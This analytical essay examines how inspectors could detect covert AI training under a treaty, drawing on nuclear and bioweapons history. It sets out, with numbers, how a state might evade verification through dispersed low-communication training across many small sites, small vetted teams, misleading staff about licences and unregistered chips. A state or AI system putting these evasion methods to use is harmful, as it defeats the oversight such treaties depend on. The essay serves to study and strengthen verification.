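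Such purchases resemble those of dual-use nuclear goods, but are much more common. Iraq had imported tonnes of maraging steel for centrifuge rotors. That steel has few buyers, and exporters can check a tube's alloy and dimensions against a control list. A transformer for a datacenter could equally well serve a steelworks. The transformers at Tarmiya became useful evidence only once inspectors could see them on site.

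Cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100s is even less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data showing that central chillers, the type such a site would probably use, serve 19 percent of commercial floor space. A government that put chillers on a control list would mostly end up investigating ordinary buyers such as hospitals and supermarkets.

Large power transformers are the best lead among these purchases. Manufacturers build them to order, often with waiting times of a year or more, so an order could reveal a big site while satellite images still showed only cleared ground. Tracking orders would help against a country that imports transformers, but China makes its own, along with chillers, generators and some of its AI chips. It could therefore equip a covert site of a few thousand H100-equivalents without ordering anything from abroad.

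## Workers, defectors and informants

A state that buys nothing abroad still has to employ people, and any of them might talk. Insiders helped expose most of the nuclear cases. A fugitive engineer explained what the Tarmiya site was for, photographs from inside al-Kibar showed that it held a reactor, and the United States reportedly had an informant among the suppliers of Iran's centrifuges. Total headcount is a poor guide to the risk of a leak, though, because most people on a big secret project don't know what they are working on.

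### Builders, operators and researchers

Construction takes by far the most people. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, more than 6,400 builders were on site every day in 2025, according to an Oracle fact sheet (Oracle, 2025). *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, a blog post by an Oracle executive (Souders, 2026), gives a later peak of 9,000 workers and a total of nearly 20 million hours worked, or about 10,000 years of full-time work.

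A covert site could be much smaller. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.3 gigawatts were running at Abilene in April 2026. Dividing all 20 million hours by that capacity gives about 67,000 hours per megawatt, which is probably too high because many of the hours went into buildings that weren't yet running. At that rate, a 130-megawatt site for 100,000 H100s would take about 4,300 worker-years, and one for the 1,000 H100s that could break the strictest proposed ban would take about 43. Putting those 1,000 chips into an existing hall would take even fewer builders.

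Few workers stay once a datacenter is running. Estimates for Abilene vary a lot. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs at one Stargate site there, and Texas Standard reported about 300 permanent jobs for the complex. Oracle, which is trying to win local support, promises nearly 1,700 on-site jobs in its fact sheet, including those at a nearby expansion. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it employed just 325 people across all its Texas datacenters.

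The researchers who design and train a model are a separate group and may never visit the datacenter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors named in the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists leave out most datacenter and supplier staff.

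A smaller team can still train a model that would break a strict treaty. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 authors on its January 2025 paper about DeepSeek-R1, a model that would have exceeded the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Not all 200 would need to know about a breach, because someone who cleans training data or tests a model on mathematics problems doesn't need to know how much computation went into it or where the chips are.

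### Who leaked from the Manhattan Project

The American wartime project to build the atomic bomb is the usual example of a huge secret. It had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944, but many more passed through it because construction sites lost 17 to 20 percent of their workers in an average month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Nearly all of them worked at the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, had a couple of thousand people at most.

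The vast majority of Manhattan Project workers did not know the project's aim, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* When one man asked at his job interview what he would be doing, he was told only that it was secret. The plants were so large and specialised that each worker saw only a small part of the process, and nobody outside the project had ever seen a uranium enrichment plant.

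The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the Soviet spies at less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured the Soviet leadership that the design was not American disinformation. Spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material in total.

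Sympathy mostly explains the difference. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. Hall approached a Soviet representative on his own initiative at 19 because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Few of the project's scientists would have done the same for Germany. So the number of people who know a secret matters less than how many of them want a particular foreign government to know it. The Americans identified Fuchs only in 1949, after decrypting Soviet cables, and never prosecuted Hall.

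Secrecy can also give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. If a few dozen well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and left their companies at the same time, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. But many AI companies already publish little about their best models, so an AI researcher's silence is much weaker evidence of a secret project than a physicist's was in 1942.

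### Biopreparat

The strongest evidence that a large secret project can avoid leaks comes from the Soviet Union. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing such weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed them. Christopher Davis, who helped debrief Biopreparat's first major defector for British intelligence, estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, with another 15,000 in Ministry of Defence facilities.

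Real civilian work provided cover, though it made up only about 15 percent of activity at any site. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe layers of cover stories. Outsiders and ordinary staff were told that an institute did civilian research, while those with more access were told that it studied defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, which worked on viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

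Many others probably guessed that they were working on weapons. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, remarked that even a beginner would soon have understood what the work was for. But they could guess this without knowing that the work broke a treaty. When the newspaper Pravda reported that the convention had come into force, it left out the two articles that contain the main prohibitions, and Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. Scientists at the military institutes did know of it, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating too.

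The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for about sixteen years. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, caused by an accident at a military plant, raised suspicions abroad, and the United States protested several times. Even so, a senior British official described the biological threat that year as nebulous. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the exposure of the programme's full scale to his defection and that of Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, in 1992.

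As with the tunnels at Fordow, outsiders had therefore noticed something but had not identified it. Pasechnik could identify it because he had run part of it, but proof took much longer. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything. Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, fifteen months after the defection, and their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. Russia admitted the violation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In that time, an AI project could finish a forbidden training run and delete the evidence several times over.

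Even Pasechnik and Alibekov knew only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain how the military meant to use the weapons. Alibekov, who took the name Ken Alibek, also became less reliable on some points. His book *Biohazard* describes supervising weapons tests and an organisation of more than forty sites, which fits the other accounts. But he also said that the Soviet Union had prepared long-range missiles to carry biological agents. Christopher Davis repeats a version of this, while the University of Maryland slides note that Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings and that American intelligence did not believe it. A defector's first account is usually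 easier to trust than later ones given to a public audience, and Khidhir Hamza's testimony on Iraq had the same weakness as Alibek's.

### Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear centre, and secretly photographed the underground plant where Israel extracted plutonium. After losing his job in 1985, he took the pictures to The Sunday Times, which published them in October 1986. The newspaper reported that only about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 staff were allowed into the plant. Its experts concluded that Israel might have as many as 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had supposed.

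Vanunu's case shows that someone who only runs the equipment can reveal what a secret plant does, although he did not expose a treaty violation, because Israel had never joined the NPT. This leak also came late, when Dimona's reactor had been running for more than twenty years and foreign governments had long suspected its purpose.

| Project | People who built or ran it | Inner group |
|---|---|---|
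| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at its peak | A couple of thousand at most, at Los Alamos |
| Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute | 4,200 | 30 with the highest clearance |
| Dimona | 2,700 | 150 allowed into the plutonium plant |
| AI datacenter at Abilene | Up to 9,000 builders, then 300 to 1,700 staff | Not at the site: named contributors range from about 200 for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,254 for Gemini |

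### The odds that a small team leaks

These histories allow a rough estimate of how often insiders talk. Four known Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Four out of about 2,000 people over two years is roughly 0.1 percent of people per year.

In the Soviet programme, 0.7 percent of the staff at Vector had full clearance. If the same share applied to all 65,000 workers, about 460 people officially knew the purpose. One of them defected in sixteen years, a rate of about 0.014 percent per person per year, or one seventh of the Los Alamos rate. If every worker had guessed the purpose, the rate would be about one in a million per person per year.

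If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of N people talks within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the yearly rate per person. The table applies both rates to a year-long AI project.

| People who know of the breach | Chance of a leak at the Soviet rate | Chance of a leak at the Los Alamos rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 200 | 3% | 18% |
| 1,254 | 16% | 71% |

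A team the size of Gemini's would have a substantial chance of leaking, but one the size of DeepSeek's would probably keep the secret for a year. These estimates rest on one defector and four spies, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of several. They may be too low, because intelligence services rarely reveal their informants and other people may have talked without it becoming public. They may instead be too high for a state that picks its staff carefully. Los Alamos needed the best physicists it could get during a war, and many of them had left-wing sympathies.

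The Los Alamos leaks also went to a government that already had agents in the United States and knew whom to approach. A treaty body with no spies would have to wait for someone to come forward.

### What a technician would notice

Whether an ordinary worker could report a breach depends on what the treaty forbids. An electrician at Oak Ridge could not have recognised an enrichment plant. A worker who installs AI servers knows what they are but may not know whether the site is legal.

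If the treaty covers sites, a worker could easily tell whether a datacenter was breaking it. Under the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a technician would need to count the servers and know whether inspectors had ever visited. If there were also a public list of monitored sites, the technician could look the building up. Builders, guards, electricians and purchasing clerks could do the same. Baker and colleagues include such people among the potential witnesses to an undeclared cluster.

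For a forbidden run at a declared site, their list of witnesses is much shorter, mainly the researchers, the officials who order the violation, the cluster's managers and anyone who tampers with the monitoring equipment. A technician might work out that the chips were training a model, because in training thousands of chips work on one calculation and a single failure can stop them all. Someone who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could estimate how much computation it used. But the managers could say that the run had a licence, or that it was several smaller runs, and the technician could not check.

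As a remedy, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors let employees use a computer supervised by both sides to privately read the parts of their employer's declarations that relate to their own work. An engineer who had spent the spring training a large model would notice if the declaration for those months described weather simulations. This check would not work if the engineers had all agreed to lie, or if the state had hidden from each of them what the others were doing.

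Workers also have to know what the treaty prohibits. Soviet readers could not learn from Pravda what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. Baker and colleagues suggest training staff and testing their knowledge of the rules. A treaty could require this in every declared datacenter, but in an undeclared one the state would control what its staff heard.

### Why someone would talk

Ideology was by far the most important motive for the Manhattan Project spies, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The penalties included death, and the essay argues that mainly self-interested people rarely take such a risk for money. Relatives helped several of the spies. The Soviet secret service pressed money on people who had volunteered out of conviction, because a spy who had taken payment would find it harder to stop or confess.

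According to the essay, money is likely to matter more as a motive in AI because private companies do most of the important work and the penalties for stealing from a company are lower. That reasoning applies to stealing a company's secrets but not to exposing a government's treaty violation, which would be a state secret protected by heavier penalties. The essay also lists nationalism as a likely motive, but it would mostly hinder inspectors. It might lead an engineer abroad to pass secrets home, but it would give an engineer on a secret national project a reason to keep quiet.

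If governments limited AI training because they thought it could cause a catastrophe, some researchers would agree, and one of them might help the inspectors out of a belief, like Hall's, that no country should have such a technology alone. The state would try to keep such people off the project. A great power has many researchers to choose from, but the United States may have less freedom to choose than China. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to figures cited in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A secret American project would have to exclude many of them or accept that some had ties to its main rival. A Chinese project could staff itself with its own nationals and would face this problem much less.

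Security measures can also deter workers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers he thought top engineers would join a startup if they were told to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, replied that only the small groups who work directly with a model's weights would need such isolation. If Nevo is right, a covert project could closely watch the few people it most needs to.

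### Protection and rewards

Proposals for AI agreements borrow mainly from financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received a total of $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. They suggest similar payments for AI, with anonymous reporting channels and legal protection that extends across borders.

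A treaty violation produces no fine from which informants could be paid a share, so governments would have to fund rewards themselves, as the United States has done for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Rewards also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone else can confirm the allegation, which is sensible but slow. They also raise the possibility of asylum, which would probably matter more than money to someone in a closed state, especially if it covered the person's family.

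Offering a reward does little good if informants cannot reach anyone. In each Biopreparat institute, the KGB ran two departments that controlled documents and communications. Pasechnik escaped because he was allowed to travel to France on business. Ordinary tools for private online communication don't protect people if the state has hacked their computers or is filming them.

Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Employees with nothing to report would go too, and all visits would last the same time, so the state could not tell who had reported something. Sending everyone might be impractical at the largest companies. The inspectors would limit what each person could reveal, to reassure companies worried about trade secrets. Interviews could also catch employees who are trying to hide something, since people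 who lie together have to keep their stories consistent.

This could work well at declared companies, but a state would not put the staff of a secret datacenter on the list. Baker and colleagues propose checking the list against publications and social media, and against the number of people such a company normally needs. Those checks might reveal that a well-known researcher was left off, but they would be much less likely to reveal the omission of a recent graduate or an electrician.

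Construction crews are harder for a state to control than a few researchers. According to Searchlight New Mexico, Oracle counted 2,105 builders at another AI campus, in New Mexico, on 30 June but could not match about 1,600 of its records to a home postcode. So a company in an open country can have thousands of people on a site without knowing where most of them live. A closed state could use soldiers, as well as builders who already work on secret bases.

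Governments also punish people who talk, partly to deter others. Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped him before his story appeared, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Iran hanged Alireza Akbari, the man said to have exposed Fordow. Both punishments came too late to protect the secret. Governments rarely disclose more after losing an insider, but Iraq did when Hussein Kamel fled, because it expected him to talk. A state conducting a forbidden training run might respond to a defection by finishing the run faster or moving the weights.

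Wasil and colleagues list two simple ways to defeat whistleblowers, which are strict secrecy and a small organisation. The second is becoming easier.

### AI that does the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work. The company used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Researchers may also take on more projects as Claude leads more of the work, so the company could not necessarily do without a quarter of its staff.

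In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that AI can replace engineers before it can replace the people who decide what to try and judge whether it worked.

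A covert project may not need much of that judgement, because a state that wants to exceed a compute threshold could follow published methods, which is mostly engineering. If AI agents let a team of 200 shrink to 30, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 18 percent to 3 percent at the Los Alamos rate. Nobody has shown that 30 people could do this today, but the trend is making concealment easier.

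Automation would shrink research teams more than the workforce that handles the chips. People would still have to build the hall, connect the power and replace failed parts, and parts fail often in large clusters. These workers understand the least about what the chips are computing, but they could easily see that the chips exist. As research teams shrink, inspectors will therefore depend more on rules that a technician can check, such as a limit on the number of chips at an unregistered site.

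Baker and colleagues suggest one way to replace the lost human witnesses. Where AI systems do research, a treaty could require developers to train them to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could remove that training from its own copy, but the people who removed it would also know about the violation.

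## One large site or many small ones: evidence from distributed training

A state that wants to train secretly on 100,000 H100s could split them among a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, linked over ordinary networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that single large datacenters are easier to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations. A dispersed run would weaken both advantages. But chips train a model less efficiently when they are far apart, and the state would have a hundred sites to keep secret instead of one.

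### Why chips exchange data

Training repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and calculate a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. They then adjust the weights.

To save time, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch, so each group gets a slightly different gradient. The groups average their gradients at each step and all make the same adjustment, because the copies would drift apart if each group used only its own gradient. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that chips normally update each other several times a second.

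A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange of gradients is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training took roughly 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

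### Exchanging data less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site independently trains a full copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, so they all start the next round with identical weights. This works because when sites start from the same weights and train on similar data, their weights move in broadly similar directions. The researchers found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold.

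Later methods also shrink each exchange. Sites round the numbers they send more coarsely, or send only the largest changes and add the rest to the next round's. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in parts while training continues, so the chips hardly wait.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need for all the sites to keep pace with one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and sends back the combined result. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns. The Google team trained models of up to 9 billion weights on eight such groups. The models scored about as well on text and image tests as models trained in the ordinary way, and training them used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips,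 each failing about once a year, 88 percent of the capacity did useful work, compared with 58 percent in ordinary training.

Google developed the method to cope with broken hardware, but it would also let a run survive the loss of a site to inspectors.

### The largest dispersed runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over the public internet. At least 70 participants contributed in total, up to 20 at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold.

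The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier runs. The Consilience figure assumes the usual six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text).

| Run | Weights | Computation | Most participants at once | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 14, with 112 H100s | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
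| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 20, with at least 160 B200s | 94.5% |

Participants are not the same as sites, since several could have rented chips in one datacenter.

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dispersal. Google's tests isolate it better, but on much smaller models. Dispersed runs can also go badly. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24 percent on a four-choice exam, where random guessing would average 25 percent.

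Companies have trained larger models across fewer sites. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split between two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the model.

According to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models. That figure is about right for the models of 2025. Epoch AI put the largest dispersed runs at a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch's range for those runs went up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 6 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Covenant-72B used 0.08 percent of that. Epoch also estimates that the computation in leading models grows about fivefold a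 year. At that rate, Covenant-72B would be between 0.01 and 0.02 percent of the newest models in the autumn of 2026.

Covenant-72B probably still held the record for distributed training in July 2026, when Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) called it the largest by number of weights. That April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a much larger successor.

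For a treaty, distributed training should be compared with the proposed limits rather than with the leading models. Training Covenant-72B took nearly half the computation at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and 48 times the level above which they would monitor it. The project was public, rewarded participants for supplying chips, and used the work of at most 20 participants at a time.

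The 0.1 percent figure is also weak evidence of what a state could do. Epoch AI concludes that dispersed training at the scale of leading models is technically feasible, but that the groups now attempting it probably won't reach that scale this decade because they can't gather enough chips. A state that already had the chips would not face that obstacle, nor would it have to check the work of anonymous strangers.

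### What dispersal costs

Sites that train separately improve the shared model less per operation, so dispersed chips waste some of their computation even when they never wait for data. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch extrapolates this to a factor of about six for 10,000 sites, and the same rule gives about 2.5 for a hundred.

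At 40 percent of rated speed, 100,000 H100s in one place would reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest proposed threshold for a ban, in about nine and a half months. Spread over a hundred sites, the same chips would need about 23 months to train a model of the same quality. Adding sites would speed this up, but each new site would make the others less efficient. To finish in nine and a half months, the state would need about 300 sites and 300,000 chips in total.

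These figures extrapolate far beyond a result from eight sites. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models, and a state could probably reduce it by connecting its sites with its own fast cables. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs and found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small for any proposed registration rule, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. His simulation also extrapolates, because the experiments behind it used at most 16 copies of a model.

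### The chance of finding one site in a hundred

A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1.3 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts or so at which analysts can reliably pick out datacenters in satellite images. A hundred such sites use as much electricity in total as one site with 100,000 chips, but no single building stands out.

If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of finding a single large site, splitting it into a hundred small ones would lower the state's risk of discovery only if outsiders had less than a 2.3 percent chance of finding each small site. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, so the chance of finding at least one site is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the chance of finding each one.

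| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one of 100 | Sites found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 2.3% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 99% | 5 |

The 0.9 chance of discovering the large site is an assumption. If a well-hidden large site had only an even chance of discovery, each small site's chance would have to be below 0.7 percent for dispersal to help. If the large site's chance is 0.9 but the state uses the 300 small sites needed to finish as quickly as the single cluster, each small site's chance would have to be below about 0.75 percent.

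Dividing the cluster into only a few sites would probably make it easier to detect. Ten sites would draw 13 megawatts each, still large enough for analysts to recognise in images. If analysts had a 50% chance of finding each site, they would almost certainly find at least one.

Nobody has measured how often outsiders find small AI sites, but two secret programmes give rough rates for other kinds of site. Western governments and the IAEA had learned of 11 of the 20 main sites in Iran's Amad Plan after about fifteen years, or roughly 5 percent per site per year. The Soviet programme Biopreparat had 52 sites and ran for about sixteen years before a senior insider exposed it, which is one exposure in roughly 830 site-years, or 0.12 percent per site per year. If a state had a hundred sites, outsiders would almost certainly find at least one within a year at the Iranian rate, but would have only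 an 11 percent chance at the Soviet rate.

For a closed great power, the Soviet rate is probably a better guide than the Iranian one, because Iran was watched unusually closely and a small AI site looks more ordinary than a nuclear one. At the Soviet rate, dispersal would be worthwhile.

### Whether the sites are independent

The formula assumes that outsiders' chance of finding one site doesn't depend on whether they find the others. In practice they may miss all the sites for the same reason. Suppose analysts try a new way of spotting small clusters in electricity records, and there is a 50 percent chance that it doesn't work at all. If it works, it has a 4.6 percent chance of finding each site. The average chance per site is still 2.3 percent, but the chance of finding at least one is now about 50 percent instead of 90, because the method fails half the time.

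Shared suppliers and managers have the opposite effect, since one lead can expose many sites. If each site had a 1 percent chance of discovery, adding a separate 30 percent chance of someone in the central office talking would raise the overall risk from 63 to 74 percent, and that person could also name most of the sites. In Iraq, the plant at Ash Sharqat was a copy of the one at Tarmiya, so analysts who recognised one could recognise the other. AI sites that one ministry built to one design would have the same weakness.

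Finding one site may lead inspectors to the others, because they could read the serial numbers on its chips and ask the manufacturer who bought the rest of the batch. This would work for chips sold by a foreign company, but a state that makes its own chips could refuse to answer.

The data links between sites are less useful to inspectors. The participants in Covenant-72B downloaded at no more than 500 megabits a second and uploaded at no more than 110, which a good home or office connection can handle. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and a state controls the networks on its own territory. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as having very little value, even against private companies. A foreign intelligence service that broke into one site's computers might still find the addresses of the others.

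Companies operating legally may also start to link their datacenters, so the links would not be suspicious by themselves. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, although Epoch expects developers to build much larger single sites first.

A state could also use datacenters it has already declared. To prevent that, Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 to limit how much data can enter and leave each group of chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not share training updates. The limit has to get tighter as developers get better at compressing updates.

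### What finding one site achieves

Inspectors who find a colocated cluster have found the whole run, but if they find and close two or three of a hundred small sites, the state loses 2 or 3 percent of its capacity and the rest can go on training. They would have to find most of the sites to stop the run. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time.

Finding one site could still prove a breach, depending on the treaty. An unregistered group of 1,000 H100s would break the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and would need a licence under Miotti and colleagues' draft. But Aguirre's proposal requires licences only from 1,000 H100s upwards, so a slightly smaller site would break no rule unless inspectors could connect it to the others. Even under a strict rule, the state could blame a company for failing to register the site, leaving inspectors without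 proof of a national project.

Dispersal makes random inspections more useful. Suppose a country has 5,000 datacenters of about this size and inspectors visit 18 of them in a year, the number of inspections Rahman cites for American and Russian nuclear sites. If one of the 5,000 is covert, the inspectors have a 0.4 percent chance of visiting it. If a hundred are covert, they have a 30 percent chance of visiting at least one. This works only if the covert sites are on the inspectors' list, and a state could put servers in buildings that nobody counts as datacenters.

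### Staff, chips and purchases

Every site needs people to install, guard and repair its servers. Rahman points out that a small team in one secure building could in principle run a colocated cluster, whereas a dispersed run needs more staff as the number of sites grows, and any staff member might reveal the project.

Suppose that 20 people at each small site know enough to report it, 2,000 in all, and that 300 people at the single large site do. If insiders leak at the same rates as at Los Alamos and in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the chance that somebody reports the large site during its run of nine and a half months is between 3 and 21 percent. For the dispersed run, which lasts 23 months, the chance is between 42 and 98 percent. The state could reduce this risk by telling its technicians that their site had a licence.

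| | One site | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|
| Power at each site | 130 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Time to match a 10^27 FLOP run at one site | 9.5 months | About 23 months |
| Chance that an insider reports it in that time | 3 to 21% | 42 to 98% |
| Chips needed to finish in 9.5 months | 100,000 | About 300,000, at 300 sites |
| Cost of those servers | $3.1 billion | About $9.5 billion |

Dispersal hides the heat, the power supply and the buildings, but increases the number of people who could reveal the project. To finish on time, the state would also need three times as many chips, which would triple the gap in any chip accounts. Purchases of cooling and electrical equipment would probably become less conspicuous.

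Rahman thinks a chip registry would work especially well against dispersed runs because they need more hardware. He would combine it with chips that report their own location. If thousands of chips stopped reporting at once, inspectors would know something was wrong even if they could not tell where the chips had gone. But most chips already in use can't report their location. Douillard and colleagues trained a model on two generations of Google chips at the same time, so a state could supplement newer chips with old, unregistered ones.

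Rahman expects registries and inspections to be moderately effective against a state, but expects whistleblower programmes to do little because the people who know are under the state's control. Baker and colleagues treat large, decentralised collections of chips as a separate possibility for inspectors to rule out. They count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and say the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Spreading chips across many sites increases the number of accomplices, so the state has to rely more on their loyalty.

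### Centrifuges in small halls

A state could also disperse centrifuges over small halls, and would lose less than by dispersing chips, because the halls don't have to exchange anything while they run. A hall with 1,000 P-2 machines could turn natural uranium into roughly one bomb's worth of material a year by itself, and ten halls could make ten times as much.

The state would also gain less, because a hall of that size is already hard to spot from above. Analysts can recognise a large AI cluster, but they usually can't recognise the smaller sites it could be divided into.

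Each hall would still need uranium gas, so the state would have to hide the plant that makes the gas and the deliveries from it.

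## What inspectors can prove once they have found a datacenter

Inspectors who get inside a secret nuclear plant can usually show what it was for. Uranium and plutonium have few uses outside the nuclear industry, and handling them leaves traces that are hard to remove. A datacenter, by contrast, is lawful in itself, and the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. The building looks the same whichever job they are doing.

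### Dust and dates

IAEA inspectors take environmental samples mostly by wiping surfaces with squares of cotton cloth. Work with uranium nearly always releases some dust, and laboratories can analyse single grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Such a grain contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure the share of uranium-235. If a state declares that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent uranium-235, and a grain from the plant's floor is enriched to 60 percent, either the declaration is false or the grain came from elsewhere.

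Ordinary cleaning rarely removes every particle of uranium. In 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where it suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran delayed the sampling for months and renovated the building. When inspectors finally took swabs in August, they still found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. Uranium particles at al-Kibar also survived the bombing and demolition of the site.

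More drastic cleaning can work. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran tore down the buildings and removed soil before inspectors sampled the ground in 2004, and the inspectors found no nuclear material. Particles can also have an innocent or partly innocent origin. Inspectors found highly enriched uranium at Natanz in 2003, and Iran said it had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. Two years later, after comparing the particles with parts from Pakistan, the IAEA judged that most of them probably had.

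The North Korean case shows how much samples can prove. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant with cloths, and laboratories worked out when the plutonium on them had been separated.

They could do this because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. After t years:

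americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium from one operation should give one ratio, but the Yongbyon samples gave several, which pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. In mid-1992 the formula would give ratios of about 16, 10 and 5 percent for those years. The waste North Korea presented did not match its plutonium either, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste that inspectors had not seen.

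The samples proved that the declaration was false, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing. The amount could have been a few grams, or enough for one or two bombs, as American intelligence thought possible.

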